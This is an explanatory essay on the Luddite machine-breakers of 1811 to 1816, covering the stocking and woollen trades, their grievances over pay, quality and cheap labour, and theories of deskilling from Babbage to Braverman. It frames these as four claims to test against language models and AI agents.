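# The Luddite objections to machinery and whether they apply to large language models

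## What does it mean to say that a machine deskills work?

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816, first around Nottingham and then further north. They signed threatening letters as Ned Ludd, an apprentice stocking-maker near Leicester who, according to legend, had taken a hammer to his own machine. Kevin Binfield, the editor of an anthology of Luddite writings, says in NPR's *Get with the times — here's what a 'Luddite' means today* (2026) that there is no evidence Ludd ever lived. In their letters and declarations, the workers complained that owners used machines to hire cheap, untrained labour, cut pay and sell inferior goods. Much of that complaint is now called deskilling, and it has come back with language models, the AI systems that write text and computer code on request.

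In ordinary speech, a Luddite is someone opposed to change, especially technological change (Merriam-Webster's *Word of the Day*, 2022). This sense is fairly recent. The earliest use of the word in Wordorigins.org's entry *Luddite* (2025) is from the London *Times* of January 1812, and for more than a century afterwards writers used it, rarely, for the machine-breakers themselves. The entry's first example of the wider sense is from 1947, when a writer in a Houston newspaper denied wanting "a Luddite attitude toward atomic energy". The word is now used as an insult. NPR quotes the technology investor David Friedberg dismissing the prediction that AI will destroy jobs as "a Luddite idea". Brian Merchant, a journalist who wrote a history of the rebellion, replies that the Luddites objected to the use of machinery to exploit people, not to machinery itself. Merchant calls himself a Luddite,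 so he is not a neutral source. But the history of the stocking trade supports at least his claim that they did not object to machinery itself, since stocking workers had earned their living at a machine for generations.

### How England made its textiles around 1800

That machine was the stocking frame, invented in 1589. It had a separate needle for each loop, so the worker, called a framework knitter, formed a whole row of stitches at once. Knitters worked these frames by hand, though popular accounts, including NPR's, often say the Nottingham men smashed automated power looms. Knitting Together's *The 1844 Royal Commission* counts 29,595 frames in use in 1812, and Postles (2019) places 39 per cent of Britain's frames in Leicestershire and 32 per cent in Nottinghamshire.

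Many frames stood in workers' homes. According to Barrow upon Soar Heritage's *The Organisation of the Industry*, the man operated the frame, his wife seamed the stockings, and she and the children wound yarn on to bobbins. The yarn came from a merchant called a hosier, who also sold the finished goods. Once a week, usually on a Saturday, the knitter took his stockings to the hosier's warehouse and was paid by the dozen. Many knitters instead dealt with a middleman, who kept part of the price.

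Most knitters could not afford a frame. Hosiers bought frames, rented them out by the week, and preferred to give work to the people who rented from them. Knitters owed rent even when they were ill or had no yarn. The best figures come from an official inquiry of 1844, a generation after the Luddites. A narrow second-hand frame then cost £4 to £8 and rented for a shilling a week, so two or three years' rent paid for a machine that usually lasted at least twenty. Knitting Together, citing the same inquiry, reports that rent and other expenses could take a third of a knitter's wage. Owners also had a reason to rent out more frames than they had work for, because they collected rent on idle frames too.

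Wool was different, at least in Yorkshire. The House of Commons committee's *Report on the state of the woollen manufacture* (1806) describes several thousand small masters there who bought their own wool, made it into cloth at home with their families and a few hired journeymen, and sold it in public halls at Leeds, Halifax and other towns. Merchants bought the cloth unfinished and had their croppers dress it for sale. Croppers were skilled men who raised and cut the surface by hand.

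These small masters used machinery too. Public mills near every manufacturing village ran costly machines for hire, at what the committee called an easy rate, and the clothier carried his goods there and back. He feared the factory, where he would work for wages on cloth that belonged to somebody else. The committee thought the fear baseless, "at present at least", because the factories it looked into made no more than 8,000 pieces a year, while the county recorded about 466,000 in 1805. The difference lay in the terms of access to the machine, since the clothier could hire one and keep his independence, while the knitter who rented one depended on his landlord for work.

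The other support of the old system was apprenticeship. An Elizabethan statute set the term at seven years, and Knitting Together's *The first thing a man needs after food is clothing* describes a boy born in 1702 who began seven years of learning the frame at 13. It is doubtful that the work needed so long. *The Industrial Revolution*, an economic history, says that a person could learn weaving in two or three years and that many of the best workmen had never served a regular apprenticeship. It also says that the Yorkshire weavers, who valued apprenticeship as a defence against the factory, had themselves let a five-year term become customary, and that one witness expected nine tenths of the workmen to lose their places if Parliament enforced the statute. The seven-year term therefore reflected both the difficulty of the trade and the wish to restrict entry to it. A worker who complained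 of "untrained" competitors might have meant that they lacked skill or only that they had not served the required term.

### Deskilled jobs, lost skills and skills never learned

A machine deskills a job when it changes the work so that people with less training can do it. The economists Autor and Thompson give a modern example in *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026). Inventory clerks in American warehouses and shops once tracked stock and worked out prices, which took some training. Computer systems and handheld scanners took over those tasks and left the clerks with counting and stocking shelves. More people could then do the job. Between 1980 and 2018, employment rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, while average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, fell from $14.30 to $12.43, according to the underlying journal article, Autor and Thompson's *Expertise* (2025).

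Accounting clerks' work, by contrast, became more skilled. Software took over their filing and simple arithmetic and left the problem-solving, so the job became harder to enter. Their pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17 an hour, while their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. Inventory clerks' work became less skilled, yet their number grew, which shows that deskilling is not the same as job loss.

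Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations. Where automation removed an occupation's more expert tasks, pay fell and employment rose, and where it removed the simpler ones, the reverse happened. Their measure of expertise is indirect (a task counts as expert if its description uses rare, specialised words), and they concede that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen simply because fewer clerks could do all the work anyone wanted. Taxi driving, another of their examples, is harder to interpret because regulation had previously limited the number of taxis. The number of American taxi drivers rose by 209 per cent between 2000 and 2018, according to lecture slides from MIT (2026), and Wladawsky-Berger (2025) summarises the case as one of falling expertise and falling wages. But some of the new drivers may have joined because the rules loosened, even if the work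 was no easier. As with apprenticeship, it is hard to separate the effects of looser entry rules from those of deskilling.

Job loss also poorly describes what happened to the knitters in the first decades after the Luddites. The number of frames rose to 48,482 by 1844, and Knitting Together dates the gradual move into factories to the years after 1845. This does not fit the claim, which Autor and Thompson quote from the economic historian Joel Mokyr and colleagues, that factories wiped out frame knitters "quite rapidly" after 1815.

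Skill loss happens to a person who can no longer do something because a machine now does it. Crowston and Bolici (2025), in *Deskilling and upskilling with AI systems*, describe a company that relied so heavily on its accounting software that its accountants could no longer carry out one of their procedures without it. This became a problem when the company switched to a less automated package.

A job can keep its entry requirements while the people in it lose skill. Airline pilots still need long training despite autopilot, but their skill at flying by hand fades if they seldom do it. *Flight rules for clinical AI* calls this decay predictable, and also reversible so long as pilots keep practising on routine flights. Workers can also keep a skill that employers no longer need. A cropper who lost his place to a machine could still dress cloth as well as before, but employers had stopped paying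 for that skill.

Never-skilling is the failure to acquire an ability because a machine does the work that used to teach it. The term comes from medical education. *AI In Dental Education* (Quinn, 2026) describes a student who has an AI system produce the diagnoses and treatment plans, appears fluent, and moves on through training without learning to reason through a case alone. This differs from losing a skill, because the student never had it, and it can happen even though dentistry still requires a degree. Quinn presents never-skilling as a risk that theories of learning predict, and says the early evidence comes only from outside the clinic.

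It can be hard to tell whether someone has lost a skill or never gained it. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* uses the Air France crash of 2009 to illustrate how automation erodes skills. The automatic system handed control to the crew after a faulty speed reading, and the aircraft stalled over the Atlantic. But in the passage the paper quotes from the accident report, investigators blame the lack of any training in manual flying at high altitude, which sounds closer to never-skilling. Medical writers describe another risk, mis-skilling, in which a person learns the machine's mistakes as if they were knowledge. According to *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, this can happen at any stage of a career.

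Not every lost skill is a harm. People who own calculators stop doing long division, and few of them miss it. Belshaw (2026), in *On deskilling, mis-skilling, and never-skilling*, argues that we should ask who decided to give up the skill. He follows Harry Braverman, whose book *Labor and Monopoly Capital* made deskilling a standard topic in the 1970s, in distinguishing between dropping a skill by choice and having management automate it without the worker's consent.

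Finally, levelling means that the gap between weak and strong performers narrows when both use the same tool. In a study of 5,179 customer-support agents that Crowston and Bolici review, an AI assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 14 per cent on average. Novices and low-skilled agents improved by 34 per cent, while the most experienced hardly improved. Crowston and Bolici count this as deskilling, because a worker no longer needs to be as skilled to perform well. But there is reason to distinguish levelling from deskilling, because the study measured people who already held the job. It does not show whether an employer could hire people without the usual preparation, or would choose to. Some tools do not level at all. Among coders of medical records, whom Crowston and Bolici also discuss, the more experienced gained more from an AI system because they could judge its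 suggestions faster.

### The complaint about goods

The Luddites objected to machinery's effects on goods as well as on workers. Their mass-production argument holds that cheap goods made in bulk drive out better ones and damage the trade's reputation. Their main example was the cut-up, a stocking or glove cut from wide knitted cloth and sewn together instead of knitted to shape.

The argument has two steps. A cut-up stocking looks much like a proper one and costs less, so the maker of proper stockings has to match the price or give up. Later, buyers find out what they bought and stop trusting all stockings from that district, including the good ones. Both steps depend on buyers being unable to tell the difference in the shop. If they can tell, cheap stockings may simply reach people who could not afford the better kind.

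This claim can be true where the claims about workers are false, and vice versa. The 1806 committee credited machinery with improving the quality of English exports as well as lowering their price, and a machine might do that while reducing the skill the job requires. Cut-ups are an example of the opposite case. Whatever they did to the trade's reputation, they were not its worst-paid work in the decades before 1844. Knitting Together lists them among the new lines in which a worker could then earn 11 shillings a week, when basic stocking knitters got about 7.

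### Language models, agents and the four claims

A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that writes text and code on request. During training, a computer adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model predicts well how a passage will continue. Developers then train it further to follow instructions. An agent is a language model set up to carry out a long task by itself, using tools such as a code editor or a browser. For example, an agent can fix a bug in a program by reading the code, changing it, running the tests, and trying again if they fail. By late 2026, the strongest models can draft articles, stories and reports and do research-level mathematics. As agents, they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

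According to Autor and Thompson, these systems differ from earlier machines because they learn from examples. Older software could do only what a programmer could write down as explicit rules. That protected much skilled work, because people cannot state the rules they follow when they make a compelling argument or recognise a friend in a baby photograph. A system that learns from examples can pick up such abilities without being given the rules.

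Language models don't necessarily deskill every job they are used in, because the same task can be the easy part of one job and the hard part of another. In Autor and Thompson's example, proofreading is a chore for a professor but a professional skill for an editorial assistant. A model that proofreads well could leave the professor with a more expert job and the assistant with a less expert one.

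Taken apart like this, the Luddite case comes to four claims, each of which can be put to stockings or to software:

1. The machine lets cheaper workers do skilled work. This is job deskilling, and it needs evidence that people with less training turn out work that employers and buyers accept.
2. Skilled workers' pay and jobs suffer. Pay and employment need separate checking, since the clerks' moved in opposite directions.
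3. Bad goods in bulk ruin the trade. This is the mass-production argument, and it turns on what buyers can see and what good producers do in response.
4. Control passes to whoever owns the machine. The rented frame is the model here, and the Yorkshire mill that worked for hire is the counter-example.

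## What did the Luddites object to?

The Nottingham knitters set out much the same complaints in two documents in the first weeks of 1812. The first was a threat, a declaration dated 1 January from "Ned Lud's Office, Sherwood Forest". The second was an appeal to Parliament, a set of resolutions that delegates of the trade passed at a Nottingham inn on 17 February. The knitters did not ask owners in either document to give up a type of machine altogether.

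By then the disturbances were almost a year old. Most of the dates below come from Randall's *Engines of Mischief* (2006).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February and March 1811 | Knitters at Arnold, near Nottingham, disable frames, then smash about fifty on 11 March |
| 26 March 1811 | Hosiers recommend a return to the old prices, and the attacks die down by summer |
| 10 November 1811 | Raid at Bulwell; frame-breaking soon spreads to Derbyshire and Leicestershire |
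| 22 February 1812 | Croppers begin smashing shearing frames near Huddersfield in Yorkshire |
| 20 March 1812 | The Frame-Breaking Act becomes law |
| April 1812 | Crowds attack power-loom factories in Lancashire and Cheshire; Yorkshire Luddites fail to take Rawfolds mill and murder another mill owner, William Horsfall |
| January 1813 | Trials and executions at York |
| 28 June 1816 | Raiders destroy more than fifty lace frames at Loughborough |

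All three regions were short of work and food. Britain's trade war with Napoleon had cost exporters much of their American market, and the harvests of 1810 and 1811 were poor. The delegates at Nottingham blamed their troubles mainly on the war and less on their employers.

The Frame-Breaking Act made it a capital crime to destroy a stocking or lace frame. An Act of 1788 had already set a penalty of up to fourteen years' transportation to a penal colony. The Home Secretary, Richard Ryder, told Parliament that the government had tried everything else, and Lord Byron spoke against the bill in the House of Lords. The threat of hanging did little to help prosecutors. Nottingham's town clerk warned that his informers would not give evidence that might cost a man his life. Judges seem never to have passed a death sentence under the Act, because they preferred older laws. The authorities hanged 17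 men at York in January 1813, according to The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd*.

### The declaration of January 1812

The knitters' declaration, reproduced in Marxists Internet Archive's *A Luddite Manifesto in Nottinghamshire, 1812*, opens with a legal argument. The knitters claimed that a charter from Charles II allowed them to destroy any frame that made goods "in a fraudulent and deceitful manner". The Act of 1788 conflicted with this claim, so they declared it void, arguing that its promoters had deceived Parliament.

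This argument was legally weak, since a royal charter does not override a later Act. Historians also differ on what powers the charter gave. Randall accepts that it let knitters destroy frames that made "spurious articles", while Roberts (2017), in *Rural Luddism and the makeshift economy of the Nottinghamshire framework knitters*, mentions only a power to fine people for bad work and to destroy the goods. The knitters believed they were enforcing the rules of the trade after the government had stopped doing so.

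The knitters then listed the frames they would break. They threatened lace frames that made certain cheap kinds of net, including "single press", for which the worker pressed the stitches once instead of twice. They also threatened lace frames whose owners ignored the rents and prices fixed in 1809 and 1810, silk frames whose work did not match its stated gauge (the number of stitches to the inch), and frames whose owners did not mark goods by quality. Finally, they threatened any frame whose worker did not get his wages in coin.

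The Luddites targeted a frame because of what it made or what its worker earned. An owner could save it by changing the product or paying the agreed price.

### The resolutions of February 1812

The 106 delegates who met in February wanted Parliament to do much of what the January declaration had threatened to do by force. Luddite Bicentenary's *17th February 1812* (2012) prints their address in full. They resolved that cut-ups, stockings and gloves made by cutting and sewing, were dragging down the plain and ribbed branches of the trade and would eventually lose them to foreign competitors. They made an exception for breeches and waistcoat pieces, so they accepted cutting and sewing where buyers expected it.

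They wanted makers to mark stockings and gloves with the frame's gauge and its number of jacks (small levers in the frame). This would protect "both the Public and the Workmen" from fraud. For the workmen, the marks presumably protected their pay, since a hosier who passed off coarse work as fine could also underpay a knitter by grading his fine work as coarse.

The demand that employers pay for net by the "rack", a fixed count of meshes, reflected a similar worry. The delegates said that other ways of calculating pay let employers cheat, and that the cheating was profitable only while it stayed secret.

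They asked Parliament to ban several cheap kinds of net: single-press cotton net, a type called two-course-hole net, and any net made from single cotton yarn. As a fallback, they proposed fining anyone who sold machine-made net without a stamp showing its "real Quality". This early call for compulsory labelling was moderate, because it would have allowed cheap net to stay on the market as long as buyers knew what they were getting.

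The delegates were angriest about payment in goods. Some employers paid with food or other articles instead of money, and the delegates claimed that workers lost up to half their earnings this way. They called the practice unlawful and dishonourable.

The knitters complained of untrained labour, or colting, only in a note after the resolutions in their address, and they did not connect it with any machine. The committee recommended a test case under the Elizabethan apprenticeship law, which fined a master forty shillings for each month he employed a man who had not served seven years. Colting was still a serious concern, though, and Binfield (2004) counts it as one of the two main grievances when the attacks began. But colts could work at ordinary frames. The cheap labour came from a failure to enforce the entry rules, and the knitters looked to the courts to stop it.

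Parliament did take up a bill to regulate the trade. The Commons weakened it, and in July the Lords threw it out.

### Why the price agreements failed

Both documents arose from a series of broken promises on pay. A group of 139 hosiers agreed a list of prices with their workmen in 1805. In March 1811, after the first attacks, Nottingham hosiers recommended that the trade pay the old prices for fully fashioned work, meaning work knitted to shape. They improved the offer in November, and a newspaper republished the 1805 list in December. Each time, some hosiers ignored the agreement and the frame-breaking resumed.

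Robert Baker, a London magistrate whom the government had sent to Nottingham, explained how this happened in a letter of February 1812, included in The National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest?* In many places a fifth of the knitters had been out of work before the troubles began. Some hosiers offered them particular kinds of work at reduced rates, and they accepted because they needed the work. Those hosiers could then undersell the ones who paid in full, who lost sales in London and changed their own terms. Baker thought that resentment of the hosiers who underpaid had been "the leading feature" of the attacks from the start.

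His account is useful because he was there to suppress the frame-breakers. It also implies that wages could have fallen without any change in machinery. Randall adds that during the boom after 1802, people outside the trade bought frames to rent out, which drew in more workers than the trade could employ once demand fell.

### Bulwell, November 1811

The raid at Bulwell, a village north-west of Nottingham, shows how the knitters chose their targets. A hosier there, probably Edward Hollingworth, received a letter from Ned Lud. The writer told him either to take down his frames or to stop paying in goods and have his work made "in full fashon".

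On the night of 10 November a party of men attacked Hollingworth's house. Gunfire drove them off and killed one of them, John Westby, whom Roberts has traced in the parish records as a young widower with two children. The others regrouped, forced their way in and smashed all the wide frames and, in revenge, the furniture. They left the standard frames alone, which both Randall and Griffin, in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, treat as significant.

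Knitters had long used the wide frame without dispute to make pantaloons and other articles, but using its cloth for cut-up stockings was new. This took much less skill than fashioning a stocking on the frame, and women and apprentices could do it with little training. The Luddites therefore objected to Hollingworth's wide frames both for the goods made on them and for the people who could work them. The raid alone isn't enough to show which mattered more, though the letter mentioned only the goods and the pay.

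Observers at the time also disagreed about what the Luddites objected to. The *Nottingham Review* reported in December that men were breaking frames because the goods made on them were "deceptive to the eye", not because the frames were of a new design. The Duke of Newcastle, the king's representative in the county, told the Home Office that a new machine had allowed manufacturers to employ women in place of men. The machine was not new, but it may have allowed manufacturers to replace men with women, as he said.

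Other raiders were less selective, and by the end of November they were also breaking ordinary frames that worked at reduced prices, and some frames because women worked them. In January 1812 a gang broke five stocking frames at Lenton, all of which had been working at the full price, according to the reward poster. The owners had an obvious reason to claim this, but Baker also admitted that he could find no motive for some of the attacks.

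### The Yorkshire croppers

Randall compares three letters in the Luddite style that manufacturers in different parts of England received within about three weeks of each other in the spring of 1812. One writer told George Rowbottom, a hosier near Nottingham, to give out no work except at full price, in full fashion and of the proper size. Another told a Mr Smith, who finished woollen cloth near Holmfirth in Yorkshire, to get rid of his "detestable Shearing Frames" by the end of the following week, and threatened to send at least 300 men to destroy them if he refused. Smith had to give up his machines to comply, while Rowbottom could do so by changing his terms.

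The croppers demanded more because they had more to lose. A cropper's hand shears weighed forty or fifty pounds, and the finish of the cloth depended on his skill. Two machines threatened this work. The gig mill, which the law had forbidden since the reign of Edward VI, raised the surface, or nap, and the shearing frame cut it. According to Binfield, the frame required less skill and experience than hand cropping but could not match its quality.

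The croppers had first relied on old statutes, which Parliament repealed in 1809 after mill owners campaigned against them. Horsfall had installed shearing frames near Huddersfield in 1807, and others, including William Cartwright at Rawfolds, followed from 1809. When trade declined, the small master dressers who still finished cloth by hand could not match the large mills' costs, and some reluctantly bought frames too.

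James Brook of Honley, one of these small masters, had taken his new shearing frame apart for fear of an attack. The Luddites came anyway, smashed it, and left the rest of his shears undamaged. This resembles Bulwell, except that the Honley raiders distinguished between a machine and hand tools. Luddites did not always make that distinction. A servant swore that on 6 March, at Linthwaite, thirty or more men with blackened faces broke ten pairs of shears and a brushing machine. Their leader threatened to blow up the premises if they came back and found any machinery set up.

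The campaign worked for a time in the small workshops. By early April most of the small masters had dismantled their frames or lost them. That left the large mills, whose owners could afford to defend them. About 300 men broke into Joseph Foster's mill at Horbury on 9 April. At Rawfolds, a few days later, Cartwright and a party of soldiers fired on the attackers from behind stone barricades, and two attackers died of their wounds. Horsfall was murdered before the end of the month.

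### Power looms and food riots in Lancashire

The third letter went to Thomas Garside, a cotton manufacturer in Stockport. Its writer, "General Justice", gave him seven days to remove the machines that prepared his yarn for power looms, and threatened to burn the factory if he didn't. The writer said he was giving notice because a fire would also injure the other masters who shared the building, and he vowed to destroy all steam looms, whoever owned them.

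Steam-driven looms became worth using for coarse calico only in about 1811. Larger manufacturers began to install them when handloom weavers' piece rates were already falling. The weavers first tried to negotiate limits on the use of the looms, but failed.

The violence of April 1812 involved many people besides weavers. On 13 April spinners from Stockport, colliers and carters seized food in Macclesfield. The next day a crowd in Stockport broke into a weaving factory, destroyed the looms and cut up the cloth on them. Over the following days two men in women's clothes, who called themselves "General Ludd's wives", led parties around the district demanding food and money. At Middleton the defenders of a power-loom factory fatally wounded five rioters, and the crowd came back the next day with armed miners. On 24 April rioters burned down a mill at Westhoughton that held about 170 steam looms.

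Power looms did not threaten the miners' work. In a Manchester handbill that spring, a writer who signed himself "An Old Weaver" pointed out to them that steam engines burned coal. He also argued that spinners and weavers had the least right of anyone to complain, because machinery allowed their small children to earn a living. He meant this as an argument for machinery, but to a weaver it would have confirmed that the owners could replace him with a child.

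The motives of the Lancashire crowds are harder to determine than those of the knitters or croppers. Some people came because of the looms, some because of the price of bread, and some for political reform. The attacks are good evidence that weavers hated the power loom, but we can't tell from them how many of the rioters did too.

### Bargaining by riot

Hobsbawm (1952), in *The machine breakers*, argued that machine-breaking, which historians had long treated as a blind reaction to progress, was often a sensible tactic. He separated two types. In one, workers had no special hostility to machines. They broke an employer's property to force him to negotiate, and might as readily burn his hay or spoil his cloth. He called this "collective bargaining by riot". In the other, workers attacked new machines because they threatened workers' jobs or standard of living. He thought this second type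 was real but less common than people supposed.

Breaking frames made sense as a bargaining tactic in a trade like stocking-knitting. Knitters worked in scattered villages without strike funds, and a strike failed if enough of them kept working, but nobody could work a broken frame. Hobsbawm quotes an 1814 letter in which Nottingham's town clerk explained that knitters had stopped work at one firm, J. and George Ray, instead of breaking frames, because most of the firm's men owned their own. Other hosiers rented frames out and had thereby gained "entire control of their workmen", so the clerk thought that breaking frames was probably the best way to coerce those firms.

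Hobsbawm placed the whole Midlands movement in the bargaining type and said that it was not directed against new machinery. This fits the attacks on frames worked below the agreed price, but it fits the Bulwell raid less well, because raiders who only wanted to hurt Hollingworth would have had no reason to spare his standard frames. They objected to one use of a machine, a complaint narrower than hostility to the machine itself and more specific than a pay dispute.

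Later historians have mostly kept Hobsbawm's phrase but questioned the rest of his account. Hobsbawm wrote that organised unions hardly existed in these trades, but Randall answers that the croppers had one of the strongest craft unions outside London and that the knitters collected over 10,000 signatures for their petition within days. Randall sees Luddism as a mixture of industrial, radical and revolutionary protest that changed from place to place and month to month. Binfield concentrates on the letters and songs, and finds that the Midlands writers kept appealing to principles the government had once endorsed.

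Navickas, in *Luddism, Incendiarism, and the Defence of Rural 'Task-scapes' in 1812*, places the Luddites in a longer history of people defending customary rights, much of it in the countryside. She objects to treating them as an early stage in the growth of a working class. Using a farmer's diary, she shows that farmers near Wakefield took down their threshing machines in April 1812 because of rumours that the Luddites would come for them next. In May, somebody burned a barn a few miles away that had a threshing machine inside.

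Roberts emphasizes the villages more than other historians do. He counts 123 episodes of frame-breaking in Nottinghamshire, only 16 of them in Nottingham itself. He describes village knitters who were poor, had lost the use of common land to enclosure, and took little part in the Nottingham union's campaign. The town supplied 2,629 signatures for the petition and the rest of the county only 2,078, although most of the frames were outside the town. Griffin, who had earlier argued that trade unionism and appeals to the law were central to machine-breaking, now accepts that Roberts is right about the villages.

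Roberts notes that much of the legal language in the documents came from lace workers, who were better paid and lived mainly in Nottingham. The January declaration is largely about lace, yet very few of the roughly 1,000 frames broken by the end of that winter were lace frames. The people who wrote the fullest statement of Luddite aims may not have done most of the breaking. The documents may therefore not fully explain the villagers' reasons, which have to be worked out partly from what they chose to smash.

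### Was the complaint about cheap labour?

A common summary of Luddism is that owners used machines to replace craft with cheap labour. The National Archives' page on Ludd's proclamation, for example, says employers used new machines "to replace skilled workers and drive down wages". This describes the croppers well and the Loughborough raid of 1816 at least in part. Navickas's *Loughborough Luddism and the Pentrich Rising* recounts that the lace manufacturer John Heathcoat had installed a new type of frame there that made production cheaper and more automatic, and that his firm had cut wages by a third.

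The summary is only partly right for the knitters of 1811 and 1812. They did complain about cheap labour and falling pay, but most of the machines involved were old, and the wide frame is the only one that clearly also lowered the skill required. Their complaint about labour was also partly about women. Roberts points out that colts were often women, and he reads the attacks on frames that women worked as a defence of men's position in the trade. Some evidence counts against his reading. In April 1812 two men shot and wounded William Trentham, a Nottingham hosier who was said to have cut the pay of two women and told them to complain to Ned Ludd.

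The summary also leaves out the quality of the goods, which takes up more of the declaration and the resolutions than untrained labour does. The knitters seem to have treated good work and good pay as one demand, since a hosier who sold cut-ups could undercut anyone who paid for full-fashioned goods. They may have stressed fraud because they expected Parliament to care more about cheated customers than about wages, but Rowbottom's correspondent, who was threatening a hosier rather than petitioning Parliament, asked for full fashion and proper size as well as full price.

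The Luddites made few demands about ownership. They threatened in the declaration to target lace frames whose owners ignored the rents and prices of 1809, but they did not object to renting as such. A clergyman, J. T. Becher, went further and urged the Home Secretary to have Parliament fix the rent of every kind of frame, hoping to drive out the speculators.

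## Why would an owner gain from making work need less skill?

An owner who hires one skilled worker to do a whole job pays the skilled rate for the easy parts too. In *The Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832), the mathematician Charles Babbage worked out how much this could cost, using pin-making as his example. He chose it because Adam Smith had used it to explain the division of labour, in which different workers do different steps of making a product.

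Smith gave three reasons why dividing the work made goods cheap: workers get faster with repetition, they lose no time switching tasks, and they invent machines to help themselves. Babbage accepted all three but thought Smith had missed the most important reason. If one person makes the whole article, he has to be skilled enough for the hardest step, and the owner has to pay him the wage for that step all day. An owner who splits the work can buy exactly as much skill as each step needs. This idea is now called the Babbage principle, although Babbage later found that an Italian economist, Gioja, had published it in 1815.

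### Babbage's pins

The table gives his figures for one pound of English pins, or 5,546 of them. Twelve pence (d) made a shilling (s).

| Step | Worker | Hours per pound of pins | Pay per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing the wire | Man | 0.36 | 3s 3d |
| Straightening it | Woman | 0.30 | 1s |
| | Girl | 0.30 | 6d |
| Pointing | Man | 0.30 | 5s 3d |
| Twisting and cutting the heads | Boy | 0.04 | 4½d |
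| | Man | 0.04 | 5s 4½d |
| Fixing the heads | Woman | 4.00 | 1s 3d |
| Tinning | Man | 0.11 | 6s |
| | Woman | 0.11 | 3s |
| Putting the pins in paper | Woman | 2.13 | 1s 6d |

The ten workers spent about 7.7 hours on the pound of pins and earned 12.87d for it. Babbage supposed that the man who did the tinning, at 6s a day, made the whole pound himself and worked as fast as the others at every step. His time would cost 46.14d. Babbage called this three and three-quarter times as much, though his figures give about 3.6. The man would need his skill for only about a seventeenth of the time. He would spend more than half of it fixing heads, which a woman did for 1s 3d a day.

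An owner saves the most when a step needs a lot of skill but takes little time. The saving also depends on having enough work to keep each specialist busy. In the French pin trade of about 1760, turning the wheel for the pointer was expensive, apparently because the man who turned it stood idle half the time while the pointer worked at another factory.

Babbage expected splitting the work to lower wages as well. Learning a whole trade took a boy five or seven years, but he could learn a single step quickly and start earning young. More parents would then send their children into that work, and the extra workers would soon bring wages down.

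His figures use pay to measure skill, which is a problem because employers generally paid women and children less than men. The woman who helped with the tinning earned half as much as the man for the same amount of time, and women and children did about nine tenths of all the hours. Part of the saving therefore came from hiring women and children rather than from needing less skill.

All of this was hand work, so an owner could cut labour costs without using machines. But splitting the work also made it easier to mechanise. Babbage observed that once each step needs only a simple tool, an inventor can join the tools together and drive them from one source of power. He described an American machine that drew, cut, pointed and headed pins by itself.

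Babbage thought the principle applied equally to mental work. During the French Revolution the government commissioned an enormous set of mathematical tables from Gaspard de Prony, who calculated that even with three or four able helpers he would not live to finish them. After chancing on the chapter about pins in Smith's book, he decided to manufacture logarithms the same way. Five or six leading mathematicians chose the formulas, seven or eight competent ones turned them into numbers, and sixty to eighty people did the sums. Nine tenths of the people doing the sums knew no arithmetic beyond addition and subtraction, yet they usually made fewer mistakes than those who knew more. Babbage expected a calculating engine to replace this last group and leave the mathematicians with the harder work.

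### Machines as a means of discipline

Andrew Ure, a Glasgow professor who greatly admired factories, gave a second reason for wanting less skilled workers in *The Philosophy of the Manufacturers* (1835). He wrote that the more skilful a workman was, the more "self-willed and intractable" he was likely to be, and the more damage he could do in a mill where every process depended on the others. The manufacturer should therefore reduce the work to watchfulness and quick hands, which young people soon learned. According to Ure, every improvement in machinery aimed to do without human labour or to make it cheaper, by replacing men with women and children or trained craftsmen with ordinary labourers. This is very close to what the croppers feared, but Ure meant it as praise. He also thought machines helped workers by taking over tiring and painful tasks.

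His example was the self-acting mule, a spinning machine that automated some of the movements a spinner had controlled by hand. A factory owner near Stockport told official commissioners that it would save him £50 a week, because he could dismiss nearly forty men who earned about 25s each. The £50 is the men's combined wages and leaves out the price of the machines. It was also a forecast, and the owner making it wanted to buy them.

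Disciplining workers and lowering wages are separate motives, although Ure treated them as one. Skilled workers whom an owner can't replace within a week can refuse a faster pace or a lower rate, and the mill stops if they stop work. An owner might pay for a machine that ended this dependence even if it saved him little in wages.

Karl Marx, in *Capital Volume One* (1867), quoted Ure at length as evidence against the factory owners. He argued that the division of labour first reduces a worker's skill to handling one tool. Once a machine handles the tool, nobody will pay for that skill, and Marx compared the worker to paper money that the government has withdrawn. The displaced workers then crowd into other trades and push down wages there. Marx also thought employers had sponsored many inventions since 1830 purely as weapons against strikes.

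Marx was critical of the Luddites. He wrote that workers needed time and experience to learn to attack the way capital used machines instead of the machines themselves. But the men who spared the standard frames at Bulwell in 1811 had already learned this.

Marx expected modern industry to need adaptable workers who could change tasks as the technology changed, so he did not think that skill could only decline. Adler's *Marx machines and skill* reports a reading that finds two accounts in Marx's work, one in which deskilling helps to drive the classes apart and a more complex one.

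### Braverman on planning and doing

Harry Braverman, who had trained as a coppersmith, combined the two motives in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). His main example was Frederick Taylor, the American engineer who timed workers around 1900 and gave them written instructions for each task. In Braverman's account, Taylor's managers collected workers' unwritten knowledge, moved all the planning into an office, and used that knowledge to dictate how each worker did each task.

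Braverman called this the separation of conception from execution. A craftsman had both planned the work and carried it out. Under Taylor's system, a few people planned and many followed instructions. Those who followed instructions needed little training, and their labour was cheaper for the reason Babbage gave. They also lost control over the work, because a worker who doesn't know how the whole job fits together can't easily argue about how long it should take.

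In metal-cutting, for example, a machinist at an ordinary lathe reads the drawing, decides the order of the cuts and sets the speed. With numerical control, which spread after the Second World War, a punched tape guides the cutting tool. A planner could prepare the tape in an office, and an operator with much less training could load the metal and watch the machine. Braverman pointed out that the technology did not require splitting the work this way, since the machinist could have learned to prepare the tape. He thought employers split it because that was cheaper and gave them more control.

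Braverman's critics accepted that employers might want work to need less skill, but doubted that they always did or that they succeeded. Andrew Friedman argued in *Industry and Labour* (1977) that managers can either supervise workers closely, which he called direct control, or give them status and discretion in return for loyalty, which he called responsible autonomy. A firm that relies on its workers' judgement may lose more by dictating to them than it saves in wages. Workers also resist, and managers sometimes give way. Braverman's defenders can answer that autonomy lasts only while workers are hard to replace, because managers have less reason to secure their loyalty if a new machine makes them easy to replace.

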